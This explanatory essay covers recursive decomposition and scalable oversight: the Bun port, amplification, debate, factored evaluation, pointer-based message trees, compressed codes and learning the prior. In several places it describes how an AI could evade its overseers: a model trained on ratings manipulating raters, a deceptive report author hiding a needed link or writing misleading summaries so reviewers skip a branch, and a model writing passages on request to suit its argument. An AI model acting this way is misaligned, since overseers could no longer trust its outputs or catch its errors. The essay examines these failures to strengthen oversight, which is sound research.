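# Recursive decomposition: judging complex AI outputs by breaking them into parts a person can read

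## Why large AI outputs are hard for people to judge

Recursive decomposition is a way of judging work that is too long or too unfamiliar for one person to judge as a whole. Someone divides the work into parts, and divides those parts again, until a person can read each piece and decide whether it is sound. A further step combines these decisions into a verdict on the whole. AI safety researchers proposed versions of the idea in 2018. They expected that AI systems would one day produce work their supervisors could not check, and this is now a practical problem in software.

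In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had copies of Anthropic's model Claude translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the original at 535,496 lines without comments and the time taken at 11 days. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The change that Sumner finally had to accept or reject added 1,009,272 lines. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the account is not a disinterested one.)

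A common guideline for how fast to read code comes from a 2006 study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, run by the firm that sold the reviewing software. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reading no faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour, in sittings of roughly an hour, because hurried or tired reviewers find fewer defects. At 500 lines an hour, the original Zig takes 1,071 hours to read and the added lines take 2,019 hours, or about fifty 40-hour weeks. With five one-hour sittings a day, which is closer to what the study recommends, reading the added lines takes about 400 working days. At its peak Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, so each minute of output takes 2.6 hours to read. These figures are rough because the study is old and a line-by-line translation is easier to follow than new code, although the reader also has to keep the Zig open alongside.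 Even at three times the pace, reading the added lines would take about four months of 40-hour weeks.

Sumner read a lot of the new code next to the original, but did not try to read it all. The port had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which worked for either language and had more than a million separate checks. For each change, two more copies of Claude looked for reasons why the code was wrong, without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and Sumner watched whether they caught real discrepancies. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages, so a person comparing the two versions could easily have missed it. Rust drops that kind of line from the finished program, while Zig keeps it, so the port lost a necessary step.

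The queue continued after the merge. Lockwood (2026), another developer, reports in the sceptical *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that 1,277 changes proposed by Bun's bot were still open on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. They examined public code from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Comments are only an indirect sign of attention, but such a large fall is hard to explain by better code alone.

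Scalable oversight is the field's name for methods of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Bodkin and colleagues quote two older definitions. One, from 2016, is about making good use of limited human attention, which is the Bun problem. The other, from 2022, is about supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the relevant skills. For example, a reader may be unable to judge a short proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, even with a whole week to study it. In what follows, the overseer is the person, or the person helped by AI systems, whose judgment a method is meant to extend. The judge is whoever decides a single step or part, and may be a person or a model.

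### Why training and deployment both need a judgment

To train a model, developers need some signal of how well it did. The rules supply that signal in the board game Go, and a person can supply it for photograph labelling. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, for which neither rules nor a person can supply the signal. Developers tend to use something they can measure instead, such as users' ratings of their own satisfaction. A system trained hard to raise those ratings may learn to manipulate the people who give them.

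After a model is trained, people still have to decide whether to merge its code or act on its advice. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer and warns against using the same checker for training and for helping people make these decisions. False alarms are acceptable in training as long as the checker misses little. But engineers will ignore a reviewer that keeps raising them, so the team accepted a few more missed bugs in the engineers' version in return for fewer false alarms.

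The simplest way to judge an output is flat evaluation, in which the judge gives the whole output a single verdict. This works for a paragraph or a short function. For a very long report, the verdict depends on what the reader happened to notice, and a score of seven out of ten doesn't show which pages raised or lowered it. Training makes this worse. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model learns from human approval, its remaining errors will be the kind that people don't notice.

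They see splitting the work as one possible remedy, if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They leave open how far this condition holds for research on AI safety, though the case for recursive decomposition largely depends on it.

### The output as a tree

If an AI system writes a 100,000-word policy report, an editor can divide it into six chapters, each chapter into six sections, and each section into six passages. That makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 passages of about 460 words, roughly a page each.

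The result is a tree, a hierarchy of parts. The whole report and each chapter, section and passage are its nodes, for a total of 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259. The passages are leaves because nobody splits them further. Depth is the number of levels of splitting, here three.

A tree with *b* branches at each node and *d* levels has *b*<sup>*d*</sup> leaves, so its depth grows slowly as the object gets longer. A report ten times as long, cut into passages no bigger than these, needs five levels instead of three. Five levels would also cut the Bun change into 7,776 pieces of about 130 lines each, under the 200 lines that the Cisco study calls a good limit for one review.

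Splitting shortens each decision from weeks to minutes, so many people can share the work and models can do some of it. It does not by itself reduce the total reading. The 216 passages still add up to 100,000 words, and someone has to decide how the six parts fit together at each of the 43 nodes above them. An overseer who wants to read less overall needs a good reason to leave parts of the tree unread.

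The same method appears in political science. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) considers an AI-written statement summing up the opinions of 1,000 people, and suggests splitting the task until a person can reliably oversee each piece.

### Amplification and debate

Amplification lets an overseer answer a hard question by passing subquestions to copies of an AI system, and then trains a stronger system on the result. Suppose the overseer wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, the overseer thinks of a smaller question that would help, a copy of the model answers it, and after several rounds the overseer writes an answer to the original question without having to read the whole document. The model then learns to give that final answer directly, without the subquestions. At first the model's help is worthless,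 and it learns only what the overseer can answer alone. Once it can handle simple questions, the overseer can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the process repeats. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. They made clear that the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

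Debate is a game in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates it with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path down it. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree because each side, playing to win, would have chosen a better line of argument if it had one. When the answer is a long document, the debaters show the judge only the small parts they disagree about, so a dispute over the policy report might narrow to one figure in one passage. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues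 treat this as something to test in each setting, though a formal analogy with complexity theory gives them some hope.

### Splitting the task or splitting the judgment

Factored generation means splitting a task into subtasks to carry it out, while factored evaluation means splitting the judgment of a finished answer into smaller judgments. In a small example from Ought, a non-profit that tested both with human participants, a participant doing factored generation has to list all the nouns in a sentence and can hand parts of the job to others. A participant doing factored evaluation has to choose the better of two proposed answers, "dog" or "cat". Sumner's port involved both. Copies of Claude translated 1,448 files separately, and other copies then reviewed the pieces.

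Ought moved from generation to evaluation in March 2019 and gave four reasons. One was that if experts can already produce good answers, it makes sense to use them as they are rather than rebuild their ability out of small steps. Ought likewise wanted to use machine learning systems trained in the ordinary way for as long as someone could evaluate what they produced. This reason looks stronger now because models have become much better at producing long work.

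Ought also thought that checking is often easier than doing, as confirming a Sudoku solution is easier than finding one. Some later evidence from code supports this. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer with a small fraction of the computing budget used to write a change still caught a large share of its known serious bugs. But their test contained only bugs that people had already identified. When they cut the reviewer's budget, performance also fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people, which is a concern for overseeing models.

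Ought also switched to factored evaluation because any interesting task needed a gigantic tree of subtasks. It considered letting experts summarise whole branches and letting an adversary choose which branches to open, and realised that this was nearly factored evaluation. Size is the weakest of the four reasons for switching, because Ought soon found that evaluation trees grew very large too.

The remaining reason is that factored evaluation compares attempts directly, so a developer can use its verdicts as a reward in training. A factored-generation tree produces an example of good work for a model to copy. No model copies perfectly, and the example alone does not show which of two imperfect attempts is closer to what the overseer wanted. Ought still expected that deployed systems would probably combine factored evaluation and factored generation.

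### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, some AI outputs are now far longer than Bun, but nobody needs to read them in full. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a program to check each step. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. One person reading 500 lines an hour full-time would need nearly 17 years to read them all. The program checks them instead, and accepts the proof only if every step follows.

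People still have to judge whether the proof establishes the right statement. That autumn OpenAI offered a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. A committee of five experts spent its time comparing the definitions and problem statements with the ones physicists and mathematicians normally use. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) likewise advises readers to run their own tests before relying on Lean code written by AI.

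Machine-checked proofs are therefore a borderline case of recursive decomposition. A program judges every leaf of the tree, and a fixed rule combines the results. Bun's test suite did part of that job, but only for behaviour that somebody had thought to test. No such program exists for the policy report. A person or a model has to decide whether a passage represents its evidence fairly, and then whether six fair passages together make a sound section.

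## Writing an object as a tree of short messages

Once the policy report is split into chapters, sections and passages, a judge at an upper node needs a short version of each part below that node, and a way to open the part when the short version is not enough. Without the short versions, a judge deciding whether the six sections of a chapter fit together would have to read all 17,000 words of the chapter, and splitting the report would have saved no reading.

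Paul Christiano, who later helped develop amplification and debate, had designed such a system by 2016 and called it meta-execution. He wanted to combine many copies of one AI agent into a more capable agent with the same values, with each copy doing only a small piece of the thinking. The copies therefore needed a way to store and inspect objects far too large for any one of them to read.

### Text and pointers

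The basic unit is a message, a short text with pointers. A pointer is a label for another message in the tree, and a reader can follow it to read that message. If pointers are written with number signs, a message might be "the list with first element #1 and remaining elements #2". Here #2 leads to another message of the same form, so a list of any length can be written in ten-word messages. A pointer can also lead to an agent, which is a copy of the AI system, or a person standing in for one, that answers questions. An agent sees only a few messages at a time, and it sees their text and labels but not what the labels stand for.

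Without pointers, questions and answers soon get too big. In a 2018 talk, Ought gave the example of asking why the protagonist of a book crashed the car. The book is too long to include in the question. Similarly, an agent can't ask another agent to write an essay if the essay has to fit in a short reply. With pointers, the question takes one line, "why did the protagonist of #1 crash the car?", where #1 points to the book. An agent can pass #1 to another agent without opening it.

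Some software for AI agents now does this for practical reasons. *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025) describes software for handling tools that return more data than a model can take in at once. The software stores each large result and gives the model a short label for it. When the model passes the label to another tool, that tool looks up the data, so the model never has to read it.

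### What an agent can do

An agent that receives a message can do four things. It can follow a pointer to look at another part of the tree. It can create a new agent and get back a pointer to it. It can send an agent a message and read the reply. It can also reply to whoever asked the question, which ends its part of the work.

In the full scheme, the first agent receives a very general question: what should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2? The reply determines what the whole system does next. An overseer who only wants to know something about a document can skip this layer and start with the specific question. In an online comment on the proposal, Donovan gave this as a best guess at the simpler version.

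The extra layer was partly for security. Christiano hoped that a text designed to mislead its reader would do less harm if no agent read more than a fragment of it. He later concluded that meta-execution alone could not provide this protection.

Ought wrote *Patchwork*, a small program that let people try a similar scheme. A participant can ask a subquestion, unlock a pointer to see what is behind it, rewrite a scratchpad, or reply. There is no separate step for creating an agent. Participants can also pass on a pointer to an answer that does not exist yet, so they can ask three questions in a row, each using the previous answer, without reading the answers in between. One problem, according to the program's notes, is that if the first question fails, the next participant may have to multiply 7 by the words "I can't answer that question".

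### Why messages never change

Nobody can change a message once it exists. An agent that asks for a sorted version of a list gets a pointer to a new list, and the old pointer still leads to the old list. The new tree can reuse all the unchanged parts of the old one. To correct one passage of the policy report, an editor creates a new passage and new messages for its section, its chapter and the top node, and reuses the other 255 nodes.

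Agents do not change either. When an agent answers a question, the asker gets back the answer and a pointer to a second agent, which remembers the exchange. The first agent is still available and has no memory of it, so the asker can put the next question to either one. This is easy with software, but nobody can return a person to an earlier state of mind. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* suggests giving the follow-up question to a different worker along with the written record, and accepting the loss of anything the first worker did not write down.

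Christiano chose these rules because they reduce what an agent must understand to behave well. In a program with editable memory, an agent that changes an entry has to know how every other part of the program uses it. Each program has its own conventions for this, and Christiano would have had to build them into the agent from the start. An agent that only answers questions just needs a sense of what makes an answer accurate and helpful. Ought gives the instruction as "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." An edit could affect work in a distant part of the tree without passing through the agent that asked, and it is much less clear what a helpful edit would be.

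The argument seems right for a process that people have to check afterwards, but the rule makes mistakes hard to fix. If someone realizes after a lot of work that the original question was badly worded, all the answers below it belong to the old wording. A later agent can look through them and reuse some, but Ought conceded that this was less convenient than editing, and was prepared to reconsider the rule. One alternative is to keep every worksheet open for improvement, and to mark a worksheet as stale when one it depends on changes, so that somebody looks at it again. This requires another procedure to decide which worksheet comes next.

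### Budgets and yes-or-no answers

Since agents can create other agents, a computation could go on forever. Christiano therefore gives the first agent a budget, for example 10⁹ operations. Looking at an object or sending a message uses one operation. When an agent sends a message and expects a reply, it must also transfer part of its budget to the recipient, which can return what it does not use. An agent that runs out must reply immediately but can use the reply to explain why it needs more.

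*Patchwork* had no budgets, so its programmers had to add a special check against endless loops. In some newer systems, a model writes its own code for dividing a long text. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) points out that this code may also never finish and that nobody can predict its cost. The paper proposes letting the model combine only a few ready-made operations whose behaviour is known.

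The final reply may be a large tree, which a program outside the system has to turn into ordinary text. Christiano's program does this by asking simpler and simpler questions. It asks for the first character of the answer and for what is left without it. It then asks for the character's code number, whether that number is zero, and whether it is even. Repeating the last two questions as the number is halved identifies the letter Y, which is 89 in the standard code, in 15 yes-or-no questions. If a reply is neither yes nor no, the program asks again. Reading a paragraph this way is slow, but a verdict on whether a document is sound may need only one question.

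### What models gain from pointers

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested a similar design on long inputs. They kept the input outside the model and at first gave the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model then wrote code to look at pieces of the input, and could call other copies of a model on those pieces. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes the simplest form of the calling step, in which the parent pauses while a child works on its own question, and only the child's answer comes back.

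The scores below are for OpenAI's GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls. The second column is for a model that had the input outside its context window but could not call other models.

| Task | Whole input given to the model | Input outside, no calls | One level of calls | Three levels of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from 1,000 documents | 0.0 (did not fit) | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
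| Questions about a body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Labelling and counting almost every entry in a list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Comparing almost every pair of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For the 1,000 documents, nearly all the improvement came from moving the text outside the model. An ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file scored slightly higher still, at 94.0. Calls mattered much more when the answer depended on almost every entry or every pair. The test with pairs had only 20 questions, so its exact scores deserve little weight, but the model failed almost completely when it read the whole input, even though the input was short enough to fit.

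These results are evidence that pointers and recursion help a model answer questions about a long text. They are weaker evidence that these methods help with oversight, because Zhang and colleagues graded the final answers and did not test whether a person could follow the steps. Their system also keeps its intermediate results in variables that the code can overwrite, so its success is not evidence for Christiano's rule against editing.

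### How much a message can hold

Christiano calls the messages that a text points to its arguments, and defines the size of a message as 1 plus the sizes of all its arguments:

size(*m*) = 1 + size(*a*₁) + size(*a*₂) + … + size(*a*ₖ)

If each node of the policy report holds up to a page of text, a passage has size 1, a section has size 1 + 6 × 1 = 7, and a chapter has size 1 + 6 × 7 = 43. The whole report has size 1 + 6 × 43 = 259, which is also its number of nodes.

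Christiano had much shorter texts in mind. *S* is a set of simple snippets, such as pieces of English that a person can read and understand in five seconds. *M*(*S*) is the set of all messages of size at most 1,000 whose texts are snippets from *S*. It is far larger than *S*. Even if *S* had only 1,000 snippets, there would be a billion ways to chain three together.

At a reading speed of 240 words a minute, a snippet has about 20 words. A 460-word passage is then a chain of 23 snippets, each pointing to the next, so its size is 23. A section has size 139, a chapter 835 and the report 5,011. A chapter therefore fits in *M*(*S*), but the full report does not. For larger objects, Christiano proposed training models to compress messages into short codes that people could not read directly.

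### One question, followed down to a leaf

Suppose the policy report advises a city to replace its 300 diesel buses with electric ones. The table shows three nodes from the report's tree. As before, the texts are page-sized, but the table includes only the main sentence of the leaf.

| Node | Text |
|---|---|
| Top node | The city should buy electric buses, which will cost £20 million less than new diesel buses over 15 years. The chapters cover the present fleet #1, the options #2, air quality #3, costs #4, electricity supply #5 and the timetable #6. |
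| Chapter 4 | Electric buses cost £70 million more to buy #4.1 and need £25 million of chargers #4.2. They save £95 million on energy #4.3 and £30 million on maintenance #4.4. Training #4.5 adds £2 million and borrowing #4.6 adds £8 million. The net saving is £20 million. |
| Passage 4.2.3 | The depots' present grid connections can supply all 300 chargers, so the estimate includes no money for new ones. |

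The overseer asks, "Does the cost estimate in chapter 4 support the recommendation?" The first agent receives this question with two pointers, one to chapter 4 and one to a message containing the recommendation, and follows both. The recommendation depends on a saving of £20 million, and chapter 4 gives the same figure. The arithmetic is also correct, since £125 million of savings minus £105 million of extra costs leaves £20 million.

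The agent still has to check the six figures, so it creates an agent for each section and asks whether the section justifies its figure. The agent for section 4.2 reads the section's text and asks six more agents about its passages. One of them opens passage 4.2.3 and replies that £25 million is enough only if the existing grid connections can supply all the chargers. The section's agent includes this condition in its reply. If the agents for the other sections report no problems, the first agent tells the overseer that the estimate supports the recommendation, provided the connections can supply all the chargers.

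That takes 44 looks (one at each of the chapter's 43 nodes and one at the recommendation) and 42 messages, or 86 operations in total. With a budget of 50, the first agent uses two looks and six messages, which leaves 42 operations, or 7 for each of the six sections. Each section's agent can then look at its section and ask about three of its six passages. If it picks them at random, there is a 50% chance that nobody reads the passage about grid connections.

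### What the tree leaves out

Now suppose a passage in chapter 5 states that two of the three depots need new grid connections, at £15 million each. The extra £30 million turns the saving into a loss of £10 million, and the recommendation loses its main support. None of the agents found this, because the first agent had no pointer to chapter 5. An agent that started from the top node could have asked about the connections, but only if it had thought to.

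The report's author could add a pointer from the passage in chapter 4 to the one in chapter 5. The size formula would then count the second passage twice, which is a minor drawback. Because existing messages cannot be changed, a new message can only point to earlier ones, so two passages cannot point to each other. The main difficulty is that someone has to notice the connection. An author who had noticed it would probably have corrected the estimate, unless they wanted to mislead the overseer, in which case they would leave the link out.

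Ought recognised the general problem that every agent can act sensibly on what it sees while the computation as a whole goes wrong and nobody can tell. It suggested a command that gives an agent a pointer to the entire tree of questions and answers, so that further agents can inspect it. In the bus example, they could collect every condition in the replies and look for evidence against each one elsewhere in the report. But these inspectors also see only a little at a time, so they may already need to be good at reasoning about large computations in small pieces, which is the ability the inspection was supposed to improve.

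The overseer also has to trust the text at each node. The definition of a message doesn't guarantee that the text of chapter 4 agrees with the six sections below it. An agent that stopped at that text would have found a correct sum and never learned that the estimate depended on the grid connections. If the AI system that wrote the report also writes the upper nodes, a careless or deceptive description can lead readers to skip the branch they need to open. Replies can also mislead. Ought warns that one wrong reply or one bad split can spoil the final answer if the agents above are not careful. Fixed messages help with a later investigation, because anyone who opens the branch will find the same words that were there when the overseer relied on the description.

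## Using a model to expand a tree too large to write down

The policy report has a size of 5,011 five-second snippets, about five times Christiano's limit for one message. An AI system that works for months will gather far more material than that, and to work efficiently it will probably have to store the material in a compact form that no person can read. This is awkward for an overseer who has to approve what the system does, including its choices about what to store and how. Christiano proposed letting the overseer judge the stored codes through a translation.

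### Judging codes that nobody can read

In the simplest case, one network, the encoder *E*, turns a photograph *x* into a short code, and another, the decoder *D*, turns the code back into a photograph. The overseer compares the original with the reconstruction, *D*(*E*(*x*)), without looking at the code. Training adjusts both networks to raise the score the overseer gives while keeping the code below a fixed size. The networks learn to drop details that the overseer does not expect to need, such as the exact pattern of gravel on a path.

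The overseer can judge work on codes in the same way. Suppose a model *f* edits codes so that a winter scene becomes a summer one. It takes a code *z* and returns a new code *f*(*z*), and the overseer can read neither. The decoder therefore translates both, and the overseer scores the pair:

*L*(*D*(*z*), *D*(*f*(*z*)))

Here *L* is the overseer's score for an input and an output, in this case a street in winter and what should be the same street in summer. An overseer who can edit photographs can also give the model examples to copy by decoding a code into a picture, editing the picture and encoding the result.

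Christiano argued that skipping the translation and training the system only on its final outputs would be impractical, because the system might use an observation months after making it, with a very long series of operations in between. With a decoder, the overseer can judge each operation separately.

The overseer's feedback can be no better than the decoder's translation of the codes that *f* returns, so Christiano's claim that the overseer loses nothing by working this way seems too strong. If the decoder leaves out a parked car, the overseer can't notice when *f* deletes it. The editing model may also learn to return codes unlike any that the encoder produces, and nobody has checked the decoder on those.

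### Repeating the compression

A translation can also be too long to read. One symbol in an efficient code might need many paragraphs of English to explain, and those paragraphs might use ideas that need explaining too. Christiano proposed working in stages, each with a new code and a stronger overseer.

In the first stage, the overseer trains an agent, *A*, to work with *S*, the set of five-second snippets. With help from many copies of *A*, the overseer can handle whole messages of up to 1,000 snippets, which is another use of amplification. Together, the overseer and these copies train an encoder to compress each message into a single symbol of a new code, *S*⁺, and a decoder to expand it. At the same time, they train a more capable agent, *A*⁺, to work directly in *S*⁺. In the next stage, the overseer works with copies of *A*⁺ to handle messages of up to 1,000 *S*⁺ symbols and train another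 encoder to compress those messages into *S*⁺⁺.

A chapter of the policy report, at 835 snippets, would become one *S*⁺ symbol. The whole report would become a message of seven symbols, one for the top node and six for the chapters. The message would be much shorter, but expanding it again would take a lot of work. The table shows the most that one symbol can expand into, assuming 20 words per snippet and 2,000 hours per working year.

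| One symbol of | Snippets | Words | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | 1 | 20 | 5 seconds |
| *S*⁺ | 1,000 | 20,000 | 83 minutes |
| *S*⁺⁺ | 1,000,000 | 20 million | 35 forty-hour weeks |
| *S*⁺⁺⁺ | 1,000,000,000 | 20 billion | nearly 700 working years |

Nobody has to read the whole tree, and getting from an *S*⁺⁺ symbol to a snippet takes two expansions. But the first expansion produces a thousand *S*⁺ symbols, which a person can't read either, whereas every node in the policy report holds a page of English. The overseer therefore needs *A*⁺ to decide which symbols to open. The case for trusting *A*⁺ depends on its training by the overseer and copies of *A*, so a mistake at an early stage can affect all the later stages.

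Compression also loses information. Christiano accepted this and hoped that an encoder would keep the most important details, but it is hard to know which details those are. In the bus example, the saving in chapter 4 depended on one line about grid connections. An encoder that kept the six cost figures and dropped that line would probably satisfy a judge who had not yet read chapter 5, and no later search of the compressed report could recover the line. Christiano called it "completely unclear" whether the proposal was realistic, and claimed only that there seemed to be no barrier in principle to supervising agents that work in unreadable codes.

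### Learning a guide from examples

In 2020 Christiano returned to this structure, this time to control what a model concludes from its training data. The scheme is known as learning the prior. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with Christiano at OpenAI, explains a simplified version using photographs of dogs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

A developer has labelled photographs in which every husky stands on snow, and unlabelled ones in which some huskies stand on grass. An ordinary network may learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky", since this rule fits the labelled photographs as well as any rule about the animal. It will then misclassify the huskies on grass. Most people would find the white-pixel rule absurd, but the people available to label the photographs don't know the breeds, so they can't supply the right answers.

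Barnes's solution is to search for a written guide, *Z*, with entries such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". People judge how plausible a guide is in itself, which gives Prior(*Z*). They also judge how likely a label *y* is for a photograph *x* if the guide is correct. The search tries far too many guides for people to judge them all, so models learn to predict both judgments. (People would compare pairs of guides or labels, which is easier than giving probabilities.) The model that predicts the judgments about labels is *f*(*y* | *x*, *Z*), which has nothing to do with the earlier *f* that edited codes. The search then looks for the guide that maximises

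log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*, *Z*)

where the sum runs over all the labelled photographs. This is Bayes' rule written with logarithms. A guide scores well if it was plausible to begin with and makes the known labels likely.

As an invented example, suppose people give the wolf-like description a prior of one in a thousand and the white-pixel rule one in a million, and both assign every correct label a probability of 0.90. The sums are equal, so the description wins by log 1,000, or about 6.9, however many photographs there are. If the white-pixel rule gave each label a probability of 0.91 instead, it would overtake the description after 626 photographs. The human prior decides between rules that fit the data equally well, as in Barnes's example, but it is soon outweighed if the bad rule fits slightly better.

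Once the search ends, people use the winning guide to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a final model learns to imitate them on the rest. People therefore handle the change from snow to grass using the guide, and the model only has to predict their labels for other photographs from the same collection.

This protects only the average answer. In an online discussion of the scheme, one reader imagined training a model on *N* human answers and then using it for 10*N* more questions. If the model gives a disastrous answer one time in 10*N*, it has about a 10% chance of giving at least one on a given set of *N* questions, but a 63% chance over the 10*N* questions it is used for. Christiano agreed, and regarded such rare failures as a separate problem that needed its own methods.

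### When the guide is longer than any library

Christiano first described *Z* as a few pages of background material containing forecasting models, assumptions and estimates of important quantities. A few pages will not match what an ordinary network can learn from billions of examples. *f* cannot make up the difference by learning the missing facts, because its training rewards it for predicting what a person with *Z* would answer, even when that answer is wrong. Knowledge that is not in *Z* does not help with that prediction, so everything useful in the data has to go into *Z*.

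The guide therefore grows. Barnes expects a text containing everything a vision model knows about images to be extremely long. Christiano imagined a full library of books, and also a text of trillions of words, perhaps many orders of magnitude larger than *f*.

At 240 words a minute, one person would need about 35,000 working years to read a trillion words. The same trillion words would fill the leaves of a tree with 12 levels of splitting if they were arranged like the policy report, with 460-word pages and six branches at every node. A reader going from the top to one leaf would read 13 pages, which would take about 25 minutes.

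Christiano proposed training a model, *M*<sub>*Z*</sub>, to produce any part of *Z* when someone asks for it, so nobody has to write the other two billion pages. The result is an implicit tree, which never exists in full because a model writes the parts below a node only on request.

The overseer could use such a guide to answer a question by judging a debate between two models. The models would argue about what to predict if everything in *Z* is true, quoting small parts of *Z*. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical account of the scheme, compares this to spending a few hours on Wikipedia before answering each question. One prediction may well need only a small part of *Z*. Estimating Prior(*Z*) is harder because it concerns the whole guide, and any estimate would have to combine judgments of its parts.

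### Why a tree instead of flat text

The most direct way for *M*<sub>*Z*</sub> to stand in for a long text is to return word *i* when someone asks for it. Christiano thought that flat text of this kind was "unlikely to be workable". The alternative was to relate a complex object to slightly simpler ones, and those to simpler ones again, until a person could read the result. He argued briefly that a careless choice of format would make the model's job too hard, and that with a tree the model has to do only "one step of unpacking at a time". The fuller reasons below are a reconstruction.

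Suppose someone asks for word 500 billion. The topic at that point depends on the length of everything before it, so one extra sentence near the beginning changes the number of every later word. The model could write the text from the start, as a chatbot does, but would have to produce 500 billion words to reach the middle. In a tree, the request is a path, such as costs, then chargers, then grid connections. At each step the model needs only the current node and the branch to open.

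An overseer can also judge each step in a tree. A person can tell whether a page about chargers fits the node above it, or write such a page as an example, but no one can tell whether "connection" is the right word in position 500 billion. Christiano planned to train *M*<sub>*Z*</sub> by amplification, which needs an overseer who can carry out or check each step.

Consistency is a weaker reason to prefer a tree. If a model answers a separate request for every word, neighbouring words may not form a sentence. With a tree, the model writes a page at a time, and the node above limits what the page can contain. Pages in different branches can still contradict each other, as chapters 4 and 5 of the bus report did.

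These are mainly objections to fetching single words by number. Having a model supply a long text one page at a time, with a good table of contents, would avoid most of the problems. But such a text is effectively a tree already, so Christiano's preference seems right.

Christiano hopes that a suitable tree exists but gives no argument that it does. Each complex idea in *Z* would have to expand into slightly simpler ones, with small steps at every level and a readable bottom. Barnes doubts that text of reasonable length can convey every kind of knowledge, and gives instructions about how proteins fold as a case where it is unclear how to help a person understand.

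An implicit tree also lacks the fixed messages of Christiano's earlier design, in which the passage about grid connections had the same words before and after the overseer opened it. In an implicit tree, the passage does not exist until someone requests it, and a model with information about why it was requested could write whatever supports its argument. A developer can prevent this by freezing the model, removing any randomness and showing it only the path to the passage. The content of unread passages is then fixed in advance, though it may still be wrong.

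Searching for the best *Z* brings back the unreadable codes, because improving a huge text by trial and error is very slow. Christiano suggested giving *M*<sub>*Z*</sub> a compact code *z* as a second input, so that each *z* produces a different tree, and searching over the codes instead. A person cannot make sense of the winning code and can read only the pages that the model writes from it on request.

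### A guide made of weights

*M*<sub>*Z*</sub> and its code generate all of these pages, so the tree can't contain more independent information than the model and code do, however long it is. Much of a trillion-word tree would restate at length what the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, already hold in a denser form. This raises the question of whether *Z* should be a text at all.

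Barnes considers making *Z* a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as a note that neuron 327 detects dog ears. People would judge the weights and the notes together. A network that detects snow and calls the result "husky" does just as well on the labelled photographs as one that recognizes the dogs. But a person who could see that the "husky" output depends only on the snow detector, and not on the ears, tail or coat, would reject the network as implausible.

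The advantage is that some parts don't have to be spelled out. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs. A text-only guide would have to take this person through the picture pixel by pixel, calculating edges. With a network that reports floppy ears and a fluffy coat, the job becomes manageable, and nobody has to explain in words how to detect ears. It remains unclear whether any set of notes would let a person use everything the network has learned.

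Christiano later moved in the same direction, writing about a year after the original proposal, in a comment quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, of having "generally moved away" from a guide much bigger than a neural network. Christiano now expected that *Z* would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary, unaligned network, and that a separate model would not output all of that network's knowledge. One likely reason is that a separate model able to explain everything the ordinary network had learned would need to know at least as much, so a developer would have to train a second network of similar ability and find reasons to trust it.

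Geoffrey Irving, one of the designers of debate, went further in April 2022 and called it "a likely endpoint" that *Z* is simply the weights. Barnes had said on a podcast in 2021 that nobody had a version of the scheme that seemed likely to work, although the direction seemed right.

If Irving is correct, learning the prior comes close to microscope AI, an older idea from the researcher Chris Olah, and Barnes saw the resemblance. In microscope AI, people train a network, use interpretability tools to study what it has learned, and apply that knowledge themselves without ever running the network. Microscope AI extracts a readable object from a trained network and learning the prior searches for one directly, so both fail if no such object exists.

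### Reading the network or translating it

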